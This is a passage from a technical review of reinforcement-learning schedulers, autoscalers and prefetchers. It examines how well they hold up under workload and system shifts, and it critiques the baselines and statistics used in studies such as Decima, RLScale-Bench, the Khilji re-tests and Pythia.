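That lower mean is less certain than it looks, because completion times varied so much. Suppose the ± figures are standard deviations over independent test runs. With *n* runs of each scheduler and spreads of *s*₁ and *s*₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two means is roughly

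$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

The last column of the table shows how many runs would make this margin smaller than the measured difference from the heuristic. Eight runs would be enough to confirm the advantage of training on the right workload, but confirming the advantage of the mixture would take 74. Confirming the 5.7-second benefit of telling Decima the average gap between job arrivals would take about 250. Fewer would be needed if the researchers tested every scheduler on the same arrival sequences and compared them sequence by sequence. The table of results doesn't include the number of runs.

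The mixed policy was trained on gaps of 42 to 75 seconds between job arrivals. The test workload's 45-second gap falls within that range, near the busy end, although Mao and colleagues describe the workload as unseen. Kirk and colleagues would call this interpolation. The result supports the claim that one policy can cover a known range of arrival rates, though it performs somewhat worse than a specialist. It provides little evidence about a gap of 30 seconds or a different mix of jobs. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that more drastic changes could occur and suggest training on worst-case or adversarial workloads.

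The experiment doesn't include the 75-second policy's score on the workload it was trained on, so it measures the performance lost to the shift but not the generalisation gap. Without that gap, readers can't tell how misleading an in-distribution test would have been.

### A bigger change that did less harm

Mao and colleagues also trained Decima on a scaled-down version of the industrial workload, with one fifteenth as many concurrent jobs as in the test. Its mean completion time was 3,540 seconds, against 3,290 for a policy trained at full scale. In a related test of system shift, a policy trained on a tenth of the executors took 630 seconds, against 610 for its matched reference. (The accompanying text calls these changes reductions, but both times are longer.)

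A fifteenfold change in the number of jobs raised completion times by about 8%, while a change in arrivals from one every 75 seconds to one every 45 seconds raised them by 60%. The settings differ in other ways, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the size of a workload change seems to be a poor predictor of how much performance suffers. According to Mao and colleagues, the policy trained on the small cluster had learned to limit each job's executors and kept doing so when many more were available. The policy trained with few jobs did less well after the change because it lacked experience with complicated combinations of jobs.

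### Learning from batches

A learned scheduler can also perform poorly when the jobs are familiar but their arrival pattern changes. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained Decima on batches, in which every job is present at the start of an episode, and tested it on jobs that arrived continuously. The policy had learned to put off large jobs. At loads above 65%, it did worse than the tuned heuristic.

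In a fixed batch of jobs, running the short ones first reduces the total completion time. Suppose a one-minute job and a ten-minute job are waiting for one machine. Running the short job first gives completion times of 1 and 11 minutes, a total of 12. The other order gives 10 and 11, a total of 21. Running the short job first delays the large one by only a minute, because the batch contains no other short jobs. But if a new one-minute job arrives every minute, a scheduler that always runs short jobs first never starts the large one.

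This failure depends on load, so a test on a lightly loaded cluster could miss it. With enough spare capacity, there are sometimes no short jobs waiting, so the large ones run.

A similar problem arose even in training with continuous arrivals. If episodes always ended at a predictable time, Decima could learn to postpone large jobs until the end, when the penalties stopped. Such policies left some jobs waiting indefinitely when arrivals never stopped. Mao and colleagues solved this by ending each training episode at a random time, drawn from an exponential distribution, so that Decima could not use the elapsed time to predict how much was left. They also lengthened the episodes as training went on, because an untrained policy quickly builds up a backlog that no reasonable scheduler would face.

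A description of the training workload should therefore include how episodes begin and end. Two simulators could use the same jobs at the same average rate and still train controllers to treat large jobs in opposite ways.

### One service's traffic and another's

Decima's main test changed only the average gap between arrivals, whereas real services differ in many ways at once. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) used day-long traces from several services, such as a product catalogue and a recommendation service, in a production cluster that handles web requests.

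In the simulation, a proxy sends each request to whichever of ten servers has the shortest queue. One request in ten takes ten times as long as it should, for example because the server is busy with background maintenance. If a request hasn't finished by a timeout, the proxy hedges by sending a copy to another server and using whichever answer comes first. Every half second, the controller chooses a timeout of 3, 10, 30, 60, 100 or 300 milliseconds, or turns hedging off.

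The score is the 95th percentile of latency, the time that 95% of requests stay under. Hedging can lower it greatly. Without hedging, 10% of requests are slow, so the 95th percentile falls among the slow requests. If every slow request gets a copy, and the copies are slow independently, both the request and its copy are slow only 1% of the time, so the 95th percentile falls among the fast requests.

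Copies also add work. Suppose servers are busy a fraction ρ of the time without hedging, the proxy copies a fraction *h* of requests, and each copy takes as much work as an original. The load becomes

$$\rho(1 + h)$$

With *h* at 0.2, a load of 0.5 rises to 0.6, which the servers can handle. A load of 0.9 rises to 1.08, and the queues grow without limit. Longer queues push more requests past the timeout, which creates even more copies. Hamadanian and colleagues saw this in some of their training runs, where queues passed tens of thousands of requests. By then every request exceeded even the longest timeout, and the only remedy was to turn hedging off.

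The right timeout for copying a request depends on the workload. Hamadanian and colleagues mention that latency can be around 10 milliseconds under one workload and 500 milliseconds under another. With a 100-millisecond timeout, the system would almost never copy requests under the first workload but could copy a large share of them under the second.

Policies trained on one service's day-long trace had worse tail latency when tested on traffic from other services. In a separate demonstration, a policy trained in advance also performed poorly on a workload very different from its training workloads.

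The cause was probably a lack of training on this kind of traffic rather than missing information. The controller's inputs included the current queue lengths, the recent arrival rate and recent processing times, which were enough to show that the traffic was different. But a policy can't learn how to use an input that hardly changes during training. Decima did better when given the average gap between arrivals, but only after training on a mixture in which that gap varied.

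A full day of traffic varies a lot, and some of the traces change smoothly while others jump or follow no obvious pattern. Even so, one day from one service did not prepare a policy for the next service. The experiment shows that such failures happen, but it covers too few services to show how common they are. It also includes only one day per service, so it doesn't show how a policy would perform on its own service a month later.

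Hamadanian and colleagues use the result to argue for retraining controllers while they run, but they don't rule out broader training before deployment as an alternative.

### Six algorithms and an untrained rule

RLScale-Bench, an autoscaler benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers more algorithms and more kinds of traffic than either of these studies. It trains six algorithms five times each on the random-walk workload, then tests them without retraining on that workload and five others. PPO, DQN and A2C choose directly among five possible changes in the number of replicas. SAC, TD3 and DDPG produce a number between −1 and 1, which the simulator converts to one of those five changes. All six use networks of the same size and train for 50,000 steps, or about 208 simulated hours.

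The table shows the average number of steps in which the service missed its target. The brackets contain the cost in ten-thousandths of a dollar.

| Controller | Constant | Periodic | Random walk (training) | Bursty | Ramp | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes rule | 0.0 (22) | 0.0 (25) | 10.8 (32) | 30.0 (25) | 0.0 (33) | 15.0 (21) |
| PPO | 0.0 (31) | 0.0 (34) | 12.6 (36) | 13.7 (31) | 0.0 (39) | 19.1 (30) |
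| DQN | 0.1 (31) | 5.3 (34) | 31.2 (36) | 17.4 (29) | 6.1 (39) | 32.5 (31) |
| A2C | 0.0 (32) | 0.1 (36) | 12.9 (42) | 12.4 (38) | 0.2 (37) | 23.3 (36) |
| SAC | 0.0 (36) | 0.0 (40) | 1.9 (41) | 8.1 (37) | 0.0 (43) | 18.9 (39) |
| TD3 | 0.5 (52) | 452.1 (52) | 475.2 (52) | 75.0 (52) | 593.2 (52) | 180.0 (52) |
| DDPG | 0.9 (11) | 753.5 (11) | 791.9 (11) | 125.0 (11) | 988.6 (11) | 300.0 (11) |

Apart from DDPG, the rule-based controller was the cheapest on every workload. DDPG always settled on one replica and was useless on anything but constant traffic. On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule but cost 24% more, and every learned controller except TD3 and DDPG had fewer violations than the rule.

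On the sudden jump, the rule had 15.0 violations and the best learned controller, SAC, had 18.9. These figures contradict Zhang and colleagues' statement that the best learned controllers also beat the rule there. The benchmark's evidence that learned controllers do better on unpredictable traffic therefore comes from the bursty workload and, for SAC alone, the random walk it trained on.

TD3's averages combine two very different outcomes. On every workload, its violation count is almost exactly 60% of DDPG's, as it would be if three of its five runs also settled on one replica and the other two had no violations. For the average cost to be 52, those two runs must have cost about 114 each, roughly ten times the cost of one replica, and ten replicas is the maximum. These two policies therefore seem to have stayed close to the maximum whatever the traffic, although Zhang and colleagues describe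 some of the TD3 runs as functional.

### Figures that don't fit the set-up

DDPG's 988.6 violations on the ramp is the highest of the counts that exceed 240, the number of steps per episode given in both the main text and the appendix. If each violation is one step, as Zhang and colleagues define it, the runs lasted at least 989 steps. PPO's 13.7 violations on bursty traffic would then be at most 1.4% of steps, instead of the 5.7% implied by 240-step episodes.

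The reported costs are also inconsistent. At the stated price of $0.01 per replica per step, one replica would cost $2.40 over 240 steps, but the reported total is $0.0011. The appendix compares this price to about $0.04 an hour for a processor, but that rate doesn't produce the reported total either.

The appendix also gives a formula for latency. With *q* requests per minute for each replica, it is

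$$50 + 0.08\,q^{1.5} \text{ milliseconds}$$

plus an unspecified penalty when the service is overloaded. No workload exceeds 300 requests a minute, and even if one replica handled all of them, the formula would give only 466 milliseconds, below the 500-millisecond limit. Every violation must therefore come from the overload penalty or from the error rate, and the appendix has no formula for either.

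The rule's counts are identical across all five random seeds, even on random traffic, so the seeds apparently changed how the agents trained but not the traffic they received. If so, the published spreads reflect differences between training runs, and there could be as few as one independent bursty trace.

Comparisons between controllers on a given workload still hold if every run had the same length and price.

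### Did PPO fail to extrapolate?

Zhang and colleagues report that PPO "generalizes successfully" to the constant, periodic and ramp workloads. They also report that violations rise to 13.7 on bursty traffic and 19.1 on the jump, and conclude that the policy fails to extrapolate to heavy-tailed traffic.

PPO's violation counts on bursty traffic and the jump are clearly higher only when compared with those on the three easy workloads. PPO averaged 12.6 violations on the random walk, where it trained, and 1.1 more on bursty traffic. The standard deviations across five training runs were 12.8 and 5.6, so the standard error of the difference is about 6 if the two sets of scores are independent. The increase of 1.1 is well below that, and the increase of 6.5 on the jump is also smaller than its standard error, which is about 10.

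The rule's violations nearly tripled when the workload made the same change from random walk to bursts, and PPO went from slightly worse than the rule to much better. This is hard to reconcile with PPO failing to generalise.

Combining cost and violations using the weights in the training reward leads to the same conclusion. Assuming that the reported 240 steps is correct and that DDPG's cost is the price of one replica, PPO's total penalty is about 20 on both the random walk and the bursty workload, while the rule's rises from about 18 on the random walk to 35 on the bursty workload. On the jump, PPO's penalty is about 26 and the rule's is about 20, so PPO fell further behind the rule than it had on the random walk.

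The jump stays within the random walk's range of request rates. Only its suddenness was new, so "extrapolation" describes it poorly. PPO held up on the bursty workload, which does go beyond the training range.

The experiment has no matched reference trained on bursts, so PPO may still have lost some performance to the shift. SAC trained on the same random walk and had a violation figure of 8.1, so at least some of PPO's violations were avoidable at a higher cost. Decima's experiment has a matched reference but no score on the original workload.

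Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their further warning that tests on the training distribution systematically overestimate performance after deployment, though the worry is reasonable in general. PPO, DQN, A2C and SAC each ran on five new workloads, and in 14 of these 20 cases they had fewer violations than on the random walk.

### A rule can suffer from shift too

The Kubernetes rule's violations on bursty traffic suggest that it doesn't cope well with change. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does, because it never trained on any workload and so can't overfit, but whether its 70% target is suitable still depends on the traffic.

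In the simulator, a reading of 70% means about 93 requests a minute for each replica, and a reading of 100% means about 136. A service running at its 70% target can therefore absorb a 46% increase in traffic before the next decision. The ramp rises by less than one request a minute in each step of a one-hour run, so the rule can easily keep up. A burst that doubles the traffic within one step overloads the service before the rule can respond.

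Engineers can leave more spare capacity by lowering the rule's target. At a 50% target, each replica handles about 64 requests a minute, so traffic can more than double before the service is overloaded, but the rule needs about 44% more replicas, ignoring rounding. At a target of about 57%, it would need 24% more replicas, matching PPO's extra cost on bursty traffic, and traffic could rise by about 81% before overloading the service.

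Zhang and colleagues call the rule calibrated, but they tested it only at 70%, the usual production setting. They use "transfer tax" for the extra resources that robust algorithms such as SAC consume under shift. SAC already cost 14% more than PPO on the random walk, before any shift, so it may keep more replicas in reserve on every workload. A rule with a lower target would do the same. Testing the rule at several targets would show whether PPO and SAC had learned to anticipate bursts or only kept more spare capacity.

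## What independent re-tests found

Researchers have worked on reinforcement learning for running services for over a decade, yet operators don't use it in production at scale. The usual explanation is that learned controllers degrade when measurements arrive late or workloads change. Khilji and colleagues re-tested three influential controllers to see whether the existing evidence supports that explanation. They found it hard to tell whether a controller looked robust because it handled a change well or because the rule it was compared with handled it badly.

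### Nine predictions registered in advance

The three controllers do different jobs:

- DeepRM, which Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, decides which waiting jobs to start on a cluster with limited processor time and memory. Its score is slowdown, the time from a job's arrival to its completion divided by the job's own duration.
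- Decima schedules the stages of Spark jobs. Its score is mean completion time.
- The Rossi autoscaler comes from Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini (2019), in *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning*. It can change both the number and the size of an application's containers, and it keeps learning while it runs. Its score is a weighted cost.

Khilji and colleagues disturbed each controller in three ways. They delayed its measurements. For Rossi's controller the delay was ten seconds, a figure based on Google's cluster manager, Borg. They made the work heavier-tailed, so that a few jobs or requests were far larger than the rest. They also added small errors to the controller's inputs, chosen to disrupt its decisions as much as possible. The heavier tail is a workload shift, while the delays and input errors are system shifts.

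For each of the nine combinations, they predicted that the learned controller would do worse than its comparator. They then ran both on the same 30 workload instances and took the 30 differences in score. To test whether the average difference could be due to chance, they flipped the signs of the differences at random 100,000 times and counted how often the resulting average was at least as large as the observed one. Because running nine tests makes a false positive more likely, they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on.

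The table shows the comparator's score minus the learned controller's. Lower scores are better for all three measures, so a positive number means the learned controller did better.

| Controller | No disturbance | Delay | Heavier tail | Input errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM (slowdown) | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi (cost) | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima (completion time) | 3.0% shorter | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

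Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held were both for Rossi, which was already losing to its comparator before any disturbance.

It would be easy to conclude that learned controllers are robust after all. Khilji and colleagues don't, and the reason is clearest in symbols. Write *L* for the learned controller's cost, *C* for the comparator's, and use the subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after the disturbance. Then

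$$(C_1 - L_1) - (C_0 - L_0) = (C_1 - C_0) - (L_1 - L_0)$$

The table gives *C*₁ − *L*₁, which shows which controller scored better. The right side of the equation shows which one degraded less. A learned controller can win by a wide margin because *L* hardly rose or because *C* rose a great deal, but only a small rise in *L* is evidence that the learned controller is robust.

### How a sound rule collapses under delay

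The most striking result in the table is Rossi's lead of 965 cost units over a simple threshold rule bundled with the system. The rule adds capacity when utilisation is high and removes it when utilisation is low. With readings ten seconds old, it kept swinging between the minimum and maximum number of replicas, and demand repeatedly reached about three times capacity.

A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose demand is constant and would keep three replicas fully busy. Every two seconds, the rule adds a replica if load is above 70% and removes one if it is below 50%. It starts with three replicas. With up-to-date readings, it goes up to five, where load is 60%, and stays there. With readings ten seconds old, it does this:

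| Time (seconds) | Replicas running | True load | Load the rule reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 14 | 10 | 30% | 60% |
| 28 | 5 | 60% | 30% |
| 36 | 1 | 300% | 50% |
| 48 | 5 | 60% | 300% |

The rule reaches the right number of replicas after four seconds, but its delayed measurements still show the old overload, so it keeps adding more. By the time the measurements show the excess, there are ten replicas, and the rule then removes too many. The cycle repeats every 44 seconds for as long as the demand lasts. If the delay is only two seconds, the same rule settles at six replicas.

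Khilji and colleagues replaced the bundled rule with a controller that follows the Kubernetes specification, with a utilisation target of 50%. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the standard controller acts every 15 seconds, ignores deviations within 10% of its target, and never reduces replicas below the highest number it has recommended in the past five minutes. The last column of the next table subtracts one comparison from the other, so Rossi's cost cancels out, leaving the difference between the two rules.

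| Condition | Bundled rule's cost minus Rossi's | Production-style rule's cost minus Rossi's | Production-style rule's cost minus bundled rule's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 | 54.2 |
| Delay | +965.1 | +23.0 | −942.1 |
| Heavier tail | −106.0 | −52.4 | 53.6 |
| Input errors | −91.0 | −36.8 | 54.2 |

Under delay, Rossi's lead shrinks from 965 over the bundled rule to 23 over the production-style rule. The last column shows that the bundled rule had the lowest cost of the three controllers in every condition except delay, where its cost was about 940 higher than the production-style rule's. An engineer who chose the comparator by its in-distribution score would therefore have chosen the bundled rule, despite its poor performance under delay.

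With delay, Rossi went from 32 units behind the production-style rule to 23 ahead, so delay hurt it less than it hurt a reasonable alternative. But that lead depends on how the rule is configured. Khilji and colleagues tried eight configurations, with targets from 40% to 70% and with or without the five-minute window. Rossi did better under delay in only three of them, by at most 62 units.

They attribute the production-style rule's steadiness to the window and the 10% tolerance. But the window can't be the main reason, because removing it improved the rule's cost relative to Rossi's. Under delay, removing the window cut Rossi's lead from 62 to 12 at a 40% target and eliminated it at 50%. The interval between decisions probably matters more. When a controller acts every 15 seconds on readings ten seconds old, each reading already reflects the effect of its previous decision. In the invented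 example, it would go from three replicas to six at once, read a load of 50% at its next decision, and stop.

The cost measure gives missed service targets a weight of 0.90, resources 0.09, and configuration changes only 0.01. It therefore barely reflects another difference between Rossi and the bundled rule that an operator would surely want to know about. In undisturbed conditions, Rossi made roughly 1,500 configuration changes in each test window, against 56 for the bundled rule. Raising the weight on changes to 0.30 makes the bundled rule's lead about five times as large, but doesn't alter which one wins in any condition.

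### What DeepRM's comparator did with late decisions

Before testing the controllers under disturbances, Khilji and colleagues checked that they could reproduce each one's normal behaviour. They succeeded with DeepRM, whose mean slowdown was 36.5, compared with 61.0 for Tetris\*, a heuristic that balances favouring short jobs against packing jobs tightly.

DeepRM's advantage makes sense because it sometimes holds back a job that would fit, which leaves room for short jobs that arrive soon afterwards. Tetris\* always starts a job if one fits. At a load of 110%, DeepRM held back a job in this way in 23.4% of time steps, and nearly all of those jobs were long. Mao and colleagues scored DeepRM on 100 new job sets from the generator used in training, so their result is in-distribution. They appear to have trained a separate policy for each level of load, so DeepRM's good scores across many loads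 don't show that one policy can handle them all.

When decisions were delayed, DeepRM's lead grew from 24.5 to 195.7, mostly because of how the test handled late decisions. A late decision can be impossible to carry out, for example because the job has already started. In the registered version of the test, the scheduler then did nothing, which happened to Tetris\* in 68.6% of steps. When Khilji and colleagues instead let the scheduler start the first waiting job that fitted, DeepRM's lead fell by 63%, to about 72.

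That is still three times the undisturbed lead, so DeepRM degraded less than Tetris\* in both versions. No operator would run a scheduler that sits idle two-thirds of the time because its instructions are out of date, so the 72 is the more useful figure, though it depends on a fallback rule that the researchers had to invent.

### Decima and the missing heuristic

Mao and colleagues reported that Decima's completion times were 21% shorter than those of the best heuristic on a real 25-worker cluster. In that test, 20 jobs arrived together, and the researchers repeated it 100 times with different jobs. The heuristic gives a job with total work *T* a share of the executors proportional to

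$$T^{\alpha}$$

Of the values of α they tried, from −2 to 2, the best was usually about −1, which gives smaller jobs more executors.

Khilji and colleagues could not repeat that comparison. The public code, *Simulator part of Decima (SIGCOMM '19)*, contains the simulator but not the modified version of Spark, and its test command compares Decima with a scheduler called dynamic partition. Khilji and colleagues trained Decima for the full 10,000 rounds and found completion times 3.0% shorter than dynamic partition's.

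The re-test shows that the released code can't be used to confirm the published figure, and that the advantage the code does produce is small. It doesn't show that the advantage shrank from 21% to 3%, because the two figures use different comparators, and one comes from real machines while the other comes from a simulator. The code's example test also has jobs arriving continuously, a setting where the published advantage was 29%.

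A test by another group more closely resembles the original comparison. *Carbon- and Precedence-Aware Scheduling for Data Processing Clusters* (2025) is about reducing emissions, but it includes Decima and a tuned version of the weighted heuristic as baselines. In the simulator, completion times were 65.4% of those under Spark's first-in, first-out scheduling with Decima and 65.2% with the heuristic. Decima had trained for 20,000 rounds, so too little training is unlikely to explain the similar results. A mismatch between training and test workloads might explain them, since Decima also lost its advantage when its own developers trained it at the wrong arrival rate.

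The same experiments show how much a weak baseline can exaggerate a learned controller's advantage. Decima's completion times were 35% shorter than those of the simulator's first-in, first-out scheduler, which gives too many executors to individual jobs and keeps others waiting. On a real cluster with 100 executors, they were 15% shorter than those of the default scheduler, which doesn't have this fault. That is an improvement over what many operators run, but the cluster test didn't include the tuned heuristic, so it's unclear whether learning was needed to achieve it.

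Khilji and colleagues also tested a scheduler that they expected to be stronger than dynamic partition. It picks the job with the least remaining work and accounts for dependencies between stages. Decima beat it in all four conditions, by 140,000 units of completion time with no disturbance, 1.8 million under delay, 410,000 with a heavier tail and 150,000 with input errors. They take this as evidence that Decima's advantage holds against a better baseline.

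Their own numbers suggest that this baseline was worse than the bundled scheduler, dynamic partition. Decima beat dynamic partition by about 716,000 under delay, 8,000 with a heavier tail and 2,000 with input errors. If Decima's scores were the same in both comparisons, the supposedly stronger scheduler did far worse than dynamic partition each time. Mao and colleagues had seen something similar with a shortest-job-first heuristic, which gave all available executors to the smallest job, wasting many of them and causing a backlog. Dynamic partition therefore remains the harder test, and Decima's wins over it were narrow except under delay.

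### Heavier-tailed work

The heavier tail is the only one of the three disturbances that changes the workload, and it affected each controller differently.

Khilji and colleagues tested DeepRM and Rossi using a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, which has a finite mean but infinite variance, so a few enormous values can dominate an average. DeepRM's lead over Tetris\* rose from 24.5 to 91.8. A plausible reason is that DeepRM holds back long jobs, which helps more as the longest jobs get longer. The slowdown metric also favors this, because a ten-step delay adds ten to the slowdown of a one-step job and almost nothing to that of a very long one.

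Rossi's deficit grew by 20.2 units against the bundled rule and by 20.8 against the production-style rule. Because the increases are nearly equal even though the two rules are quite different, the extra loss probably comes from Rossi and not from the choice of comparator. This is the best evidence in the study that a workload shift can hurt a learned controller more than a hand-written one.

Khilji and colleagues tested Decima on a workload shifted halfway from its usual database queries towards the heavier-tailed jobs in an Alibaba trace. Its average lead was 8,044, but it won only 16 of the 30 runs, and a fair coin would come up heads at least that often 43% of the time. The median difference was close to zero, and a few runs with very large gains account for the average. The corrected p-value was 0.033, but they chose the direction of each test after seeing the result. Allowing for both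 directions raises it to about 0.066. The results are best read as a tie on typical runs, with an occasional large win for Decima. Its advantage became statistically significant when the workload was shifted at least 75% of the way towards the Alibaba jobs.

### Small errors in the input

The input-error tests deserve attention despite their small numbers. Khilji and colleagues corrupted only the learned controller's inputs and let the comparator read the true state. The errors therefore can't affect the comparator, and any change in the difference between the two comes from the learned controller.

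For DeepRM and Decima, which use neural networks, they moved each input by a small amount ε in the direction that most disturbs the network's choice:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \text{loss}\right)$$

Rossi looks up its actions in a table, so they moved its readings into the wrong bucket instead.

The errors changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of states and Rossi's on 20.9% of steps, but they barely changed the scores. DeepRM's lead fell by 0.9, or 2.5% of its undisturbed slowdown, which is within the margin of error. Rossi's cost rose by 5.2 units against either rule, also about 2.5%.

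One might guess that many of the available actions are nearly as good as each other, so that a changed decision rarely does harm. Khilji and colleagues tested this by training DeepRM with a choice of three waiting jobs instead of ten. Input errors did no more damage than before, so the explanation remains open. (With a choice of only one job, DeepRM failed to learn the task.)

Khilji and colleagues are reluctant to call any of the three controllers robust enough to rely on. That seems slightly too harsh on DeepRM for input errors of this size, since it kept its lead even though its comparator had perfect information. But when they made the errors four times as large, a DeepRM run never finished.

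### When the verdict depends on the size of the change

Each of the nine results in the table is for one size of disturbance. Khilji and colleagues had also committed in advance to testing a range of sizes and reporting any reversal.

Shortening the measurement delay reversed Decima's result. The main test used the largest delay for which its simulator is calibrated, and Decima won all 30 runs by 24% to 40%. At a quarter of that delay, dynamic partition won 24 of the 30 runs, by an average of 13,305 units. Khilji and colleagues checked the code that generates the delays for rounding problems and found none. They no longer claim that Decima tolerates delay in general. The shorter-delay test is more relevant to operators whose measurements are usually only a little late.

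The performance of Rossi's bundled rule also depends on the delay. The rule was competitive at delays of up to two seconds but broke down at five seconds and above. Testing only at two seconds would have missed this failure, while testing only at ten seconds would have made Rossi look superb by comparison.

### Frozen or still learning

Rossi's result also depends on whether it keeps learning during the test. Its developers designed it to learn as it runs, and Khilji and colleagues reproduced the developers' published figures to within 0.36% with learning turned on. They then tested a copy with learning turned off, which is how researchers test most learned controllers.

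| | Still learning | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with no disturbance | 204.1 | 608.9 |
| Lead over the bundled rule under delay | +965.1 | −233.7 |

Freezing Rossi's controller tripled its cost in ordinary conditions. Under delay, where the controller had beaten the bundled rule by the most, the frozen version did worse than the rule, even though the rule was swinging between its limits. If the bundled rule's cost was the same in both tests, freezing added about 1,200 units to the controller's cost under delay, compared with about 400 in ordinary conditions.

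Khilji and colleagues treat the online version as the valid test because it matches the published design. That is reasonable, but the online controller can gather experience of the delay while it operates, so its result isn't evidence of zero-shot robustness. The frozen copy's result is closer to a zero-shot test. However, because that copy already did badly under familiar conditions, its loss under delay can't be attributed to the shift alone.

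### How far the results reach

Two of the study's three controllers, DeepRM and Decima, come from overlapping teams. Rossi's 30 test windows are slices of a single simulated run, so they may not be independent. Khilji and colleagues checked whether this mattered by resampling blocks of five or ten neighbouring windows, and none of their conclusions changed.

All the tests also ran in simulators, which leave out competition between programs for shared hardware, very short bursts of traffic and irregular timing. Khilji and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine their comparisons, because both controllers face the same simulated conditions. That justifies claims about results in the simulators, but not about which controller is better in practice, because a missing condition can hurt one controller much more than another. In their own delay test, for example, the bundled rule ranked first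 without delay and last with a ten-second delay.

Khilji and colleagues blame the state of the evidence on publication incentives, which reward gains over whatever comparator is convenient. They want researchers to justify their comparators and disturbances before testing, and to include controllers that operators actually run. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, in which a plain Kubernetes rule was cheaper than every useful learned policy, already meets part of that standard, as do the query-optimiser studies that use PostgreSQL as a baseline. The bundled rule's collapse suggests that researchers should also report how much each comparator's own score changes under the disturbance.

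## What happens on new hardware and new physical systems

Khilji and colleagues disturbed the readings that reached a controller but left the machine behind those readings alone. Moving a controller to a different machine changes more. Pivezhandi, Banisharif and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroDVFS*, built a controller for small computer boards of the kind used in vehicles and smart devices. It decides how many processor cores a program may use, which ones, and at what frequency. They developed it on Nvidia's Jetson TX2 board and then moved part of it to other boards, including Nvidia's newer Orin NX. Even between these two, several things differ:

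- The same action has a different effect. The lowest frequency setting is 0.345 gigahertz on the TX2 and 0.729 on the Orin NX, which is more than twice as fast.
- The same reading has a different meaning. A core at 60 °C is too hot on the TX2, where the limit is 50 °C, but has plenty of room on the Orin NX, where the limit is 85 °C.
- The number of actions changes. The TX2 has six cores and the Orin NX has eight, so a network with one output for each possible number of cores can't ask for seven or eight.

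A workload shift causes none of these problems. It is also easier to test, because engineers can replay new traffic against the system they already have. To test a system shift, they need the new system or an accurate simulation of it.

### Zero-shot use, recalibration and retraining

Engineers can move a controller to a new system in several ways, and each supports a different claim. In zero-shot use, they run the policy with no prior data from the new system, so a good result shows that the controller works there from the start. In recalibration, they adjust the controller using some measurements from the new system but keep most of what it has learned. The claim has to include the number of measurements. In retraining, they repeat the whole training process on the new system. Success shows that the training method works on both systems, but not that the policy transfers.

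Figures from a data sheet are a borderline case. Pivezhandi and colleagues convert each temperature reading *T* into the share of the thermal headroom that remains:

$$\frac{T_{\text{limit}} - T}{T_{\text{limit}} - T_{\text{ambient}}}$$

In a room at 25 °C, a reading of 45 °C converts to 0.20 on the TX2 and 0.67 on the Orin NX. This conversion needs only the board's published limit and the room temperature, so it seems fair to call it zero-shot. It accounts for differences in what a reading means on each board, but not in what an action does, because the formula doesn't include how quickly a higher frequency heats the core.

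A controller that learns while it runs, as Rossi's does, starts out zero-shot and then recalibrates itself. A test should therefore report the controller's early and later performance separately.

### A prefetcher that learns as it runs

A processor waits much longer for data from main memory than for data from its own caches. A prefetcher reduces this wait by guessing which data a program will need next and fetching it early. A wrong guess uses memory bandwidth that other requests may need.

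*Pythia* (Bera, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021) treats prefetching as reinforcement learning. For each memory request, the prefetcher observes which instruction made the request and how far apart the recent addresses were. It then either fetches the data at one of 15 fixed distances from the current address or fetches nothing. The reward depends on how busy the memory is.

| Result of the action | Reward when memory is quiet | Reward when memory is busy |
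|---|---|---|
| The program uses the data after they arrive | 20 | 20 |
| The program asks for the data before they arrive | 12 | 12 |
| The program doesn't use the data in time | −8 | −14 |
| Pythia fetches nothing | −4 | −2 |

Pythia keeps a table of values *Q*(*S*, *A*), which estimate the long-run reward from action *A* in situation *S*. After each action it updates the table using the reward *R* and the value of the next situation and action:

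$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma\,Q(S',A') - Q(S,A)\right]$$

The learning rate α is 0.0065, so each update closes less than 1% of the gap between the old value and the new estimate. A few hundred repetitions are still enough to halve the error, and programs repeat the same patterns far more often than that.

Pythia's values all start at the same level, so the tests do not measure knowledge carried over from other programs. Bera and colleagues fixed the inputs, the available distances, the rewards and the learning rate in advance, using 150 traces from 50 programs. They then tested Pythia on 500 traces from a different collection, which they had not used for tuning. On a simulated single-core processor, Pythia outperformed its rivals MLOP by 8.3%, Bingo by 3.5% and SPP by 4.9%. On four cores, the margins were 9.7%, 5.4% and 6.7%.

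These traces were "unseen" only in that they weren't used for tuning. In the single-core tests, the simulator runs the first 100 million instructions of a program before scoring begins, and Pythia can learn from all of them. The results support the claim that Pythia's learning rule works on new programs, which is what a chip maker needs, but they don't show that a frozen table of values would.

The comparison is reasonably fair, since the other prefetchers also detect patterns while a program runs. Bera and colleagues tuned all the prefetchers on the original 150 traces and none of them on the new 500. On the original traces, Pythia's single-core margins were 3.4% over MLOP, 3.8% over Bingo and 4.3% over SPP. On the new traces, its lead over MLOP more than doubled, while its leads over Bingo and SPP hardly changed. MLOP may have suited the new traces less well, so the larger lead isn't evidence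 that Pythia improved.

### A harder set of programs

Bera (2026), in *Mitigating the Memory Bottleneck with Machine Learning-Driven and Data-Aware Microarchitectural Techniques*, retested the same design, Pythia, on 483 newer traces. The traces came from a competition that Bera had helped to organise, but Bera had finished Pythia long before they were collected and didn't retune it. Over no prefetching, Pythia raised single-core performance by 14.8%, MLOP by 14.2%, Bingo by 11.9% and SPP by 9.1%.

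The average does not show Pythia's large loss on AI programs. Pythia beat MLOP by 3.9% on 359 traces from Google's data centres, but on 81 traces from AI programs it did 14.2% worse than MLOP and 11.2% worse than Bingo. Bera explains that these programs read through memory in long, regular streams, which suit prefetchers that fetch many pieces of data at once.

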